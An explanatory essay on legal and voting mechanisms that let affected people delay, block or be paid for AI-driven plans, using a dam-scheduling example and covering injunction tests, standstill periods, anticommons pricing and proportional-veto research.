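*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a far stricter system. Its draft treaty would ban the largest training runs, the computations that create new models, and require approval for smaller runs above a set size. A technical body could pause a run that looked dangerous, and would share information about declared runs with the United States and China so each could check them itself. Sharing this information may be necessary to persuade the two rivals to join. A country without a large AI industry would depend on the technical body to protect it.

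*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a similar tension between geopolitical rivalry and the joint action that AI's cross-border risks require. It proposes compensation based on schemes for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, in which many parties share the cost. This would help a state after it was harmed, but would not give it time to prepare.

Rival states have agreed to exchange notices before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles, because neither wanted the other to mistake a test for an attack. Each side could also detect the other's launches, so a missing notice would be obvious, but nobody can yet detect an AI training run as reliably.

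States may find it easier to agree on notices about accidents. The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe before the Soviet Union admitted what had happened. Within five months, states adopted a convention that requires them to report such accidents without delay. Under a similar rule for AI, countries would reveal less about their future projects and could still give others time to protect themselves.

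## What an objection does to the plan: delay, stop or payment

The value of standing depends on what an objection can achieve. If the farmers prove that they have a right to the spring water, a court could keep the water in the river or let the company take it and pay for it. Someone also has to decide whether the company may start storing water before the court rules.

### Consent or compensation

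*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives the standard account of this choice. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a right must buy it at a price its holder accepts, so the holder can refuse. Under a liability rule, anyone can take the right by paying a price set by a court or other public body, even if the holder would have demanded more. A rule of inalienability forbids the holder to sell the right.

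Requiring consent can defeat a plan that would leave everyone better off. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants to turn 1,000 privately owned plots into a park. Its 100,000 residents would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million. The owners value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million, which leaves $2 million to share. But if enough owners hold out for a bigger share, the total price rises above $10 million and the plan fails. The town can avoid this by forcing the owners to sell at a fixed price.

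The fixed price may be too low. An owner who wants $12,000 when the neighbours sold for $10,000 may be bluffing or may love the place, and officials can't easily tell which.

In the earlier bargaining example, the spring water was worth €5 million to the farmers and €3 million to the company. If a court set compensation at €5 million, the company would leave the water in the river. If the court mistakenly set it at €2.5 million, the company would take the water and make €500,000, and the farmers would be left €2.5 million worse off.

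According to Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, consent suits rights that are hard to value in advance but easy to trade, while compensation suits losses that are easier to value but hard to bargain over. One lost season of wheat on 2,000 farms therefore calls for compensation. An Indigenous people's claim to a burial ground calls for consent, since one group can give or refuse it and no court can sensibly price the claim. This rule of thumb gives no answer if a plan would force 2,000 families out of their homes, because their losses are hard to value and there are too many families to bargain with.

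Calabresi and Melamed would sometimes forbid a sale that harms many outsiders, such as a sale of land to a polluter. A required minimum river flow could similarly block a sale of spring water, because a town downstream might still need the water even if every farmer agreed to sell it.

Courts sometimes give objectors a payment instead of a right to refuse. In 1970 New York's highest court let a cement plant near Albany keep running, though its dust harmed its neighbours, if it paid them for the permanent damage, which a lower court had put at $185,000. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. A dissenting judge objected that the ruling licensed a continuing wrong.

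In the United States, people who want a government decision reversed may first have to argue about whether they are asking for money. A lower court dismissed a case by a group of grant recipients, partly because it thought some of their claims belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. In July, the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, revived the case without settling that question, so that the lower court could first consider whether a later act of Congress had made the case moot.

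### Ways to pause a plan

If the company stores the water while the farmers are still in court, money may be the only useful remedy left by the time they win. The law can prevent this with a fixed waiting period, an automatic suspension or a judge's order.

In EU countries, a public body that has chosen the winner of a large contract must wait before signing it. The wait is at least 10 days if the body notified bidders electronically and usually 15 days if it used other means, according to the European Parliament's *Award of public contracts*. *Directive 2007/66/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007) explains that losing bidders need this time, and a summary of the reasons, to decide whether to challenge the result. If one of them does, the public body can't sign until an independent reviewer has ruled on the challenge or on a request for interim measures, according to the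 text on EU Monitor. If it signs during the waiting period anyway, a court may have to declare the contract ineffective.

This is a good model for AI-driven plans because it combines notice, reasons, time and a penalty for ignoring them. But only companies that wanted the contract can use it. For example, patients could not use it to delay a hospital's purchase of a system for ranking them, although a rival supplier could.

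Germany weakened this protection on 1 July 2026. The law firm GvW's *2026 Public Procurement Law Amendment* (2026) explains that a bidder who loses before the review tribunal can still appeal, but the public body can sign the contract straight away. The bidder can then only seek damages, even if the tribunal was wrong. GvW doubts this will save much time, because few bidders appealed in such cases. An appeals court in Düsseldorf considers a similar rule for military purchases unconstitutional and has referred it to the Federal Constitutional Court.

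In Germany, an objection or lawsuit automatically suspends most other official decisions, according to the translation of the administrative court code published by juris, a legal database. Someone who contests an order to demolish a shed, for example, can normally leave it standing until the case ends. Taxes and urgent police orders are exceptions, and an authority can also make a decision immediately enforceable if it gives written reasons.

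Legislators can also remove the suspension by statute, particularly when third parties challenge investments or projects that create jobs. This exception matters more to the farmers because a permit for the new release schedule might well fall under such a statute. They would then have to ask a court to suspend the permit. The court can also order the authority to undo what it has already done, such as putting up a fence, but that would not bring back a dead crop.

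When an objection automatically suspends a plan, the operator has to ask for permission to go ahead, so the objector doesn't have to ask for a stop. But a hopeless objection can then delay the plan as effectively as a strong one, at least until a court steps in.

American judges decide case by case whether to pause a plan, using four factors: whether the objector is likely to win, whether the objector will suffer irreparable harm without a pause, whether that harm outweighs the harm a pause would do to the other side, and what the public interest requires. Harm is irreparable if money awarded after the trial could not make up for it. Most of the Meta employees failed to stop their layoffs because they did not show this kind of harm.

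### Posner's formula

Judge Richard Posner reduced this test to a formula in a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and the distributor it had dropped. As Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, explains, a judge has to decide on a pause before all the evidence is in. The judge may refuse one to an objector who later wins, or grant one to an objector who later loses. Posner's answer is to risk whichever mistake is likely to cost less, by pausing the plan only if

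P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the objector's chance of winning at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm the objector would suffer without a pause, and Hd is the irreparable harm the operator would suffer from one.

Suppose the farmers have a 30% chance of winning. Without a pause they would lose orchards worth €50 million, while a pause would cost the company €10 million in power sales. The amounts in the table are in millions of euros.

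| What money could repair later | P × Hp | (1 − P) × Hd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | Pause |
| 45 of the farmers' 50 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | No pause |
| 45 of the farmers' 50 and 8 of the company's 10 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | Pause, narrowly |

If money cannot repair any of the farmers' or the company's losses, the farmers get their pause even though they will probably lose the case. The two sides of the formula are equal when P = Hd / (Hp + Hd), so the farmers need just over a one in six chance of winning. If money can repair €45 million of their loss but none of the company's, they need a chance of more than two in three.

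The company could recover its €8 million from a bond, which is security the objector provides in case the pause proves to be a mistake. The distributor in Posner's case posted $5 million. The farmers could hardly afford €8 million, and they would have a 70% chance of having to cover the company's losses. American judges often accept a token bond from people who sue in the public interest, but that leaves more of the company's loss uncompensated.

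A loss can be irreparable even if a court can put a price on it. Posner considered the distributor's loss irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and might never pay. If the dam company could not afford €45 million in damages, almost all of the farmers' loss would count as irreparable. Posner also lets judges include harm to third parties, so higher heating bills would count alongside the company's lost sales.

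The farmers would have a much weaker case for a pause if the harm were only possible. In the earlier example, the plan raised the chance of a dry May from 10% to 15%, and the expected loss across the valley was €1 million a year. With a 30% chance of winning, the farmers would get a one-year pause only if it cost the company less than about €430,000 and money could not repair the crop losses.

Posner accepted that judges usually can't put numbers on the formula's terms, and he did not offer it as a new legal standard. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will called the formula "intellectually diverting" but preferred the traditional test, which leaves judges more discretion.

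The formula is also more generous to objectors than current American law. In a 2008 case about navy sonar and whales, the Supreme Court required objectors to show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm. A 30% chance is hard to describe as likely, although some appeals courts accept "serious questions" about the case if the objector has far more to lose than the other side. The formula is therefore more useful for designing a right to object than for predicting American judges' decisions.

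A pause may not last until the trial either. An injunction had stopped the dismissal of more than 1,400 employees of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In June 2026 an appeals court sent it back to the trial judge to reconsider, partly because the agency had revised its plan for the cuts, according to Mealey's *Divided D.C. Circuit Grants Limited Remand In CFPB Firings Injunction Appeal* (2026).

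### Plans that take effect within hours

Court orders take time even when judges hurry. The manufacturer in Posner's case announced on 7 June 1985 that it had dropped the distributor, and the judge granted an injunction on 8 July. The humanities scholars waited about three months for their injunction. If the dam planner controls the gates directly, the dams could be holding back water three hours after the directors approve a schedule. After a month the seedlings would be dead, though most of that water would still be in the reservoir.

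A judge can sometimes issue an emergency order within a day or two, but only for someone who already knows about the plan and has a lawyer. A planner can replace a blocked schedule with a slightly different one in minutes, so the order would have to forbid a result, such as the river falling below a certain level in May, whatever schedule caused it.

A built-in waiting period would give the farmers time without requiring a judge to act first. The company would publish the schedule and its reasons, and the software would be unable to move the gates for ten days. If someone filed a challenge, the wait would continue until a regulator ruled. The regulator would also need a deadline. Germany's procurement tribunals have five weeks to rule, which they can now extend by no more than two.

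If the plan earns the company €3 million a year, spread evenly, a ten-day wait would cost about €82,000. In the earlier example, stopping one bad five-year plan saved €10 million, so the wait would pay for itself if it stopped about one plan in 120.

The cost would depend on the season. A wait in October would cost almost nothing, because there would be no meltwater to store. If the melt lasts 60 days, a ten-day wait in the middle of it could cost a sixth of the year's earnings, or €500,000. The company could avoid most of that loss by publishing its schedule in February.

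Weekly revisions are harder to handle, because each schedule would be out of date before a ten-day wait ended. Waiting could also be dangerous during a flood. The wait should therefore apply only to changes that would take the river below an agreed level. In an emergency, the company should be able to act at once and justify itself afterwards, and it should be fined if there was no real emergency.

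### Unlawful but still in force

An objector can win in court and still see the plan go ahead. American courts normally annul an agency's decision if they find it unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) distinguishes this from an injunction, which orders people to do something or stop doing it. But in some cases courts send the decision back to the agency and leave it in force while the agency corrects it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether courts may do this.

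When a court annuls a decision, everyone the decision affects can benefit. But the US Supreme Court held in 2025 that an injunction should generally protect only the people who sued, unless protecting them fully also helps others. This limit would hardly matter in a dispute over river water, because water released for one farm also flows past its neighbours. It matters much more for layoffs, where an order protecting 26 employees can leave the others who were laid off without work.

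A dispute over oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico shows how a plan can survive a ruling against it. The US government sold the leases in March 2023. Two years later, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the government's environmental study had used outdated emissions data and had not dealt with new evidence about where the endangered Rice's whale lives. The environmental groups wanted surveys and seabed work halted until the government had prepared a proper study, but they did not ask for the leases to end.

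In May 2026, in *Healthy Gulf v. Burgum*, Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to annul an agency's sale of oil leases. Courts there consider how serious the agency's mistake was and how disruptive annulling the decision would be. The agency had since done more analysis and reaffirmed the sale, so Mehta thought it could probably justify the same decision. Oil companies had also paid almost $250 million for the leases and spent more on preparing to use them.

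The groups pointed out that they had sued before the sale, so the companies knew the risk when they bid. Mehta considered this but still gave weight to the money the companies had spent. Giving weight to spending gives operators a reason to spend quickly while a case is pending, since every euro spent makes the plan harder to undo. The damage was limited here because the companies' development plans still needed approval after further environmental review. The dam company, however, might need no further approval to keep its gates closed.

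Critics think courts should not be able to leave an unlawful rule in place. NCLA (2024), a legal group that campaigns against the power of federal agencies, argued in a court brief that courts cannot properly do so because an unlawful rule never has the force of law. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, annuls such rules by default. It annulled a rule on airline fees after the Transportation Department admitted that it had not let the public comment on an important study.

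Some remedies fall between annulling a plan at once and leaving it alone. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes a D.C. Circuit case about security screening for aviation workers. The court held that the government should have let the general public comment on the rule, but did not annul it immediately because of the security risk. Germany's new procurement law lets some unlawful contracts stand for compelling public-interest reasons, but the public body must then pay a penalty or accept a shorter contract.

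A court could combine these ideas for the dams. The company could keep its schedule through the winter, when the farmers don't need the water, but would have to abandon that schedule on 1 March unless it had corrected the fault. If the company missed the deadline and kept the gates closed, it would owe a penalty larger than its earnings from the stored water.

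## How many vetoes a plan can bear

A veto would protect the farmers' water from the dam company. But if every farm, town and fishing club on the river had one, the company could probably never change its schedule, even in ways that would help nearly everyone. Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1960s, and some of their results are simple enough to use when deciding who should have a veto.

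### What agreement costs

In their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine someone choosing a voting rule who expects to win some later decisions and lose others. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* explains that as a rule requires more people to agree, the harm this person expects from other people's decisions falls, reaching zero when everyone must agree, but the effort of reaching agreement rises. The best rule minimises the sum of the harm and the effort.

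Suppose ten villages share the river, and a plan needs the consent of k of them. Each extra village that must agree reduces the expected harm to a typical village by €10,000, but negotiating costs each village k² thousand euros.

| Villages that must agree | Expected harm | Negotiation | Total | Total if the harm doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €90,000 | €1,000 | €91,000 | €181,000 |
| 5 | €50,000 | €25,000 | €75,000 | €125,000 |
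| 10 | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |

Requiring five of the ten villages to agree is best here, but if the harm doubles, all ten should have to agree. Buchanan and Tullock likewise favour near-unanimity for decisions that change property and similar rights, because the possible losses are large.

Negotiation gets much harder as the share of parties who must agree approaches 100%. If the company needs six of ten villages to agree and one asks for too much, it can turn to another. If it needs all ten, each village can demand most of the gain for itself, and the most stubborn village may get the most.

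Buchanan and Tullock's method suits a village that sometimes gains from river plans and sometimes loses, but it cannot settle a dispute between people who already know whether they will gain or lose. A farmer below the last dam may lose every time, so he or she would want a veto over every plan, and the company would never accept that.

Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, recommends making each decision in the smallest unit that covers the harm, since it is easier to get 51 people out of 100 to agree than 501 out of 1,000. For the dams, that unit would be the river valley on both sides of the border, but no existing government has exactly that territory.

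### Twenty separate vetoes

A group of veto holders can block most plans even if each of them rarely objects. If five holders each approve 95% of plans and decide independently, 77% of plans pass (0.95⁵). With 20 holders, only 36% pass.

That might be worthwhile if the vetoes stopped the bad plans. Suppose each veto holder approves 95% of good plans but only half of bad ones.

| Separate vetoes | Good plans that pass | Bad plans that pass |
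|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 81% | 6% |
| 5 | 77% | 3% |
| 20 | 36% | Almost none |

The first few vetoes stop nearly all the bad plans, and further vetoes mostly stop good ones. If a bad plan does as much harm as a good plan does good, the best number of vetoes is four when half of plans are good and one when nine in ten are good.

These figures assume that the holders' objections are unrelated. If all 20 objected to the same plans, 95% would still pass. Real objections overlap somewhat. For example, a farmer and an angler may both want more water in May. Giving a second veto to someone with the same concerns therefore blocks few additional plans and adds little protection.

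Twenty veto holders who each took 30 days, one after another, would need 600 days, on top of any environmental review, so they should review the plan at the same time.

### When every holder sets a price

Some people who can veto a plan would let it go ahead if they were paid. In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller described buildings in Moscow that stood empty while traders sold from kiosks in the street outside. A tenant needed permission from several agencies and other rights holders, any of which could refuse. Heller called this the tragedy of the anticommons, the reverse of a shared pasture that too many people graze.

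Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, turned Heller's idea into a model. In their example, drivers need both a green and a red permit to use a car park, and a different person sells each colour.

The same mathematics applies to the dams. Suppose the company has many possible plans, with values spread evenly between nothing and €1 million, and it pursues a plan only if the plan is worth more than the total price of consent. If that price is p million euros, a share 1 − p of the plans goes ahead. With two holders, the first earns

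p₁ × (1 − p₁ − p₂)

on an average plan, and does best by charging p₁ = (1 − p₂)/2. The second reasons the same way, so each charges a third of a million. With n holders, each charges 1/(n + 1), and the share of plans that go ahead is also 1/(n + 1).

| Holders | Price each one charges | Total price | Plans that go ahead | Holders' joint income per possible plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €500,000 | €500,000 | 50% | €250,000 |
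| 2 | €333,000 | €667,000 | 33% | €222,000 |
| 4 | €200,000 | €800,000 | 20% | €160,000 |

Four holders together charge more than one would but earn less. *Fragmentation in Property* explains that each holder ignores what the others lose when it refuses. If the four formed an association that set a single price, they would earn more and the company could carry out more of its plans.

In this version of the model, every blocked plan is a waste because the holders lose nothing when a plan goes ahead, but farmers do lose something. Suppose that each of four farms would lose €100,000, so that only plans worth more than €400,000 should go ahead, which is 60% of them. Each farm would then charge €220,000, and only 12% of plans would proceed, so four-fifths of the worthwhile plans would still fail.

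Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that officials who issue permits may not want money and may be allowed to refuse only for good reason. They add that a "genuine zealot" may turn down any payment. An association could therefore solve the problem of farmers who each want a better price, but not that of a farmer who objects on principle.

### Moulin's proportional veto

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a different kind of veto. Instead of accepting or refusing one plan, people strike options off a list, and larger groups can strike more of them. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, explain the rule. With m options and n people, a group of t people can strike

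⌈m × t / n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If the planner offers 10 schedules to 100 people, a group of 31 can strike three, because 3.1 rounds up to 4. A group of 30 can strike only two.

Moulin proved that at least one option always survives the vetoes. A rule that treated everyone alike but gave groups more vetoes would sometimes eliminate every option.

Suppose 60 electricity customers want the company to store all the spring meltwater, with half as their second choice and none as their last. Forty farmers have the opposite preferences. Under a majority vote, the company would store all of it. Under the proportional veto, each group can strike one option, so the farmers strike "all", the customers strike "none", and the company stores half.

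Under the proportional veto, a longer list of options lets a smaller group strike one. Among 100 people, a group needs 51 members to strike an option from a list of two, 34 for a list of three and 11 for a list of ten. When the only choice is between the old schedule and the new one, the proportional veto is the same as majority rule. If an AI planner can draw up 50 schedules almost as easily as two, any three of the 100 people could strike one.

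Several options often survive this sort of veto. Ianovski and Kondratev found that about half do on average when many people with random preferences consider a short list. The directors would therefore still have a real decision to make.

The rule also avoids some of the difficulty of measuring losses because it uses only the order in which people rank the options. A farmer gains nothing by claiming that a lost harvest was worth twice as much. People can still misreport their rankings, and Ianovski and Kondratev show that a computer could quickly work out when this would benefit someone who expects the worst surviving option to win.

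#### Who writes the list

The company could defeat the proportional veto by choosing which options go on the list. If seven of its ten schedules dried out the fields, 31 farmers among 100 people could strike only three of them, so four harmful schedules would remain. It would be better for someone other than the company to write the list. In a procedure the economist Dennis Mueller proposed in 1978, each person adds one option to the list, which also includes the status quo, and then each in turn strikes one. Nine villages could each ask the planner for the schedule that suited it best. With the status quo, that would make ten options, and one would remain after each village had struck one.

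The proportional veto also counts people rather than what they stand to lose. In the earlier example of weighted votes, each of 100 farmers had 20 times as much at stake as each of 1,000 electricity customers. The farmers are an eleventh of the people, so they could strike nothing from a list of ten. If votes were weighted by stakes, the farmers would have two-thirds of the vote and could strike six. But somebody would then have to measure the stakes, which the simple rule doesn't require.

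### The proportional veto in AI research

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) apply the proportional veto to AI systems that have to serve many people at once. They use it to combine people's conflicting goals into one policy, meaning a rule for what the system should do in each situation, such as how much water to release at each reservoir level. There are infinitely many possible policies, so they measure a group's power as a share of all of them, and 30% of the people can veto roughly 30% of the policies. In their experiments, however, a different fairness rule did especially well.

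*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing among the endless options a language model can write. The method takes a random sample of the options, then asks randomly chosen people, one at a time, to strike the remaining option they like least, until only one is left. The number of people needed depends on how accurate the result has to be, not on the size of the population, so the method could work for a valley as well as a village.

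Researchers compared voting methods on six political topics, each with 100 simulated voters and 100 statements. Each method saw only 20 voters and 20 statements. They then measured how far the winning statement was from being safe against a veto by any group in the full population, with zero as a perfect score. On abortion, a veto-based method averaged 0.0008. The method that the Habermas Machine uses to pick group statements averaged 0.011, and choosing the statement with the most first-place votes averaged 0.087, which was worse than picking at random.

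Asking a language model to write a compromise also worked fairly well until the researchers limited the voters to conservatives. The model's statements on abortion then scored between 0.11 and 0.28, worse than the veto-based method's 0.001. A planner asked to guess what the farmers in a valley would accept might similarly fall back on what most people want. This evidence is only suggestive because the voters were language models playing roles, but the ordinary voting methods ranked in the same order in data from real elections and surveys.

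An option can survive a veto even if most people don't approve of it. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) examined 319 cases in which people judged four AI-written answers to an ethical question. They used a version of the proportional veto in which people can block only answers they disapprove of. In 52 cases, this veto let through an answer that fewer than half the people approved of. Requiring majority approval instead let through an answer that a minority could have blocked under the veto in 50 cases.

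Dong and colleagues propose a compromise that measures a group's blocking power by dividing the number of people who object by the number who approve. If 31 people out of 100 object and 69 approve, the group's blocking power is 31/69, or 45%, instead of 31%. If 50 object and 50 approve, it reaches 100%, so no option passes without the approval of at least half. This rule can reject every option, in which case the dam company would have to keep its old schedule or ask the planner for a new list.

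Longer lists also have a drawback. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) reports that the total cost to everyone of an option that survives the proportional veto can be up to 2m − 1 times that of the best option, where m is the number of options on the list. That is 19 times for a list of ten and 99 times for a list of 50. No fixed rule that uses only rankings can guarantee less than three times. A real valley is unlikely to come near these worst cases, but the company should still publish the costs of each surviving schedule before the directors choose.

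### Safeguards against hold-outs

If a law does give people a veto over a single plan, it can make holding out less rewarding in several ways.

| Safeguard | Effect on a hold-out | Risk for people with a real grievance |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, such as a fifth of landowners | One person cannot stop the plan | The person who loses most may be alone |
| Written reasons | The operator can fix or dispute a specific harm | People without advisers may explain a real loss badly |
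| Deadline, after which silence means consent | Waiting gains nothing | The operator can announce a plan during the harvest |
| Override by a public body | Refusing no longer guarantees a stop | The public body may want the project |
| Fixed compensation | Refusing does not raise the price | The price may be too low |

Buchanan and Tullock give a good example of a threshold. In some American towns, a change to the permitted use of a plot fails if the owners of 20% of the nearby property protest. An owner offered compensation has a reason to accept it, because there may not be enough other protesters to block the change.

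Thresholds can also sort good plans from bad ones better than separate vetoes do. Take eight people who, as before, each oppose 5% of good plans and 50% of bad ones. If any one of them could veto a plan, they would stop 34% of the good plans. If three had to agree on a veto, they would stop fewer than 1% of the good plans and 86% of the bad ones. If five had to agree, they would stop almost no good plans but only 36% of the bad ones.

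Requiring three members of an eight-member panel to object before a plan is blocked works only if all eight can recognise the harm. If a plan ruins one village and the other seven members come from elsewhere, the village may never find two allies. It would be better off with its own veto, which an independent body could override after hearing the village's reasons. Aboriginal landowners have a similar veto over mining exploration in Australia's Northern Territory.

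Compensation works best on people who are holding out for money. It doesn't sway those who refuse on principle, so a law that relies on it also needs an override or a threshold. A deadline is the least burdensome safeguard and any veto should probably have one, provided that it starts only when the operator has handed over the forecasts. Otherwise the operator could send the farmers 3,000 pages without the forecasts and wait for a 30-day deadline to pass.

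### A protected veto over AI research

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a veto with many of these safeguards. The veto would let universities and other research institutions stop others from using their AI research for autonomous weapons, mass surveillance or breaches of international law. It would cover the transfer and deployment of research but leave researchers free to investigate and publish.

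Under one model charter, a committee has three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two representatives of affected communities and a lawyer. A veto needs five of the eight votes. The committee has 30 days to decide and must publish its reasons. If it reaches no decision, the project goes ahead. Researchers can appeal, and the committee revisits each veto every year. Community members would receive pay and independent legal advice, which would have helped the unpaid volunteers who reviewed Seattle's surveillance technology.

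These protections against hold-outs and abuse are sensible, but they leave the affected communities with little power. Sahoo and colleagues argue that communities should hold veto authority directly, but here the communities' two representatives would need three more votes to stop anything. Opponents on the committee could also win by delaying until time runs out.

The limits of the veto are unclear too. One example of a grant condition requires review before publication, and the case studies treat publication as a point where a veto could have applied. In another example, discussing weapons in a paper can help trigger a veto, which gives researchers a reason to leave the risks out.

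A project could face the committee when it accepts a grant, licenses its results, goes into use and releases its code. If the committee approved 95% of projects at each stage, 81% would get through all four. Losing the other 19% is tolerable for research with a clear military use, but a refusal at the last stage could waste years of work. It would be fairer if the committee decided early and kept to that decision at later stages unless the facts changed.

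Sahoo and colleagues cite three precedents: nuclear inspections, export controls and the boards that approve medical research on people. The research boards come closest to a veto, since a study cannot start without their approval. But as they acknowledge, these boards consider only the study's participants and have no authority over harm to outsiders. Nuclear inspectors can report a violation but cannot impose sanctions, and governments run export controls. None of the three shows that a veto works when the people a technology harms hold it.

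The paper's mathematical model does not show it either. In a chain of six institutions without a veto, the model's default settings make only 13% of responsibility enforceable. With a veto, the figure is 100%, because the model assumes that the veto works. Sahoo and colleagues say researchers still need to study real veto decisions.

Licences would be the best place to start, because a university that licenses a face recognition system can write limits into the contract, inspect how the buyer uses the system and end the licence if the buyer breaks the terms. Once the code is in a public repository, anyone can copy it, and a later veto would mostly bind people willing to obey it.
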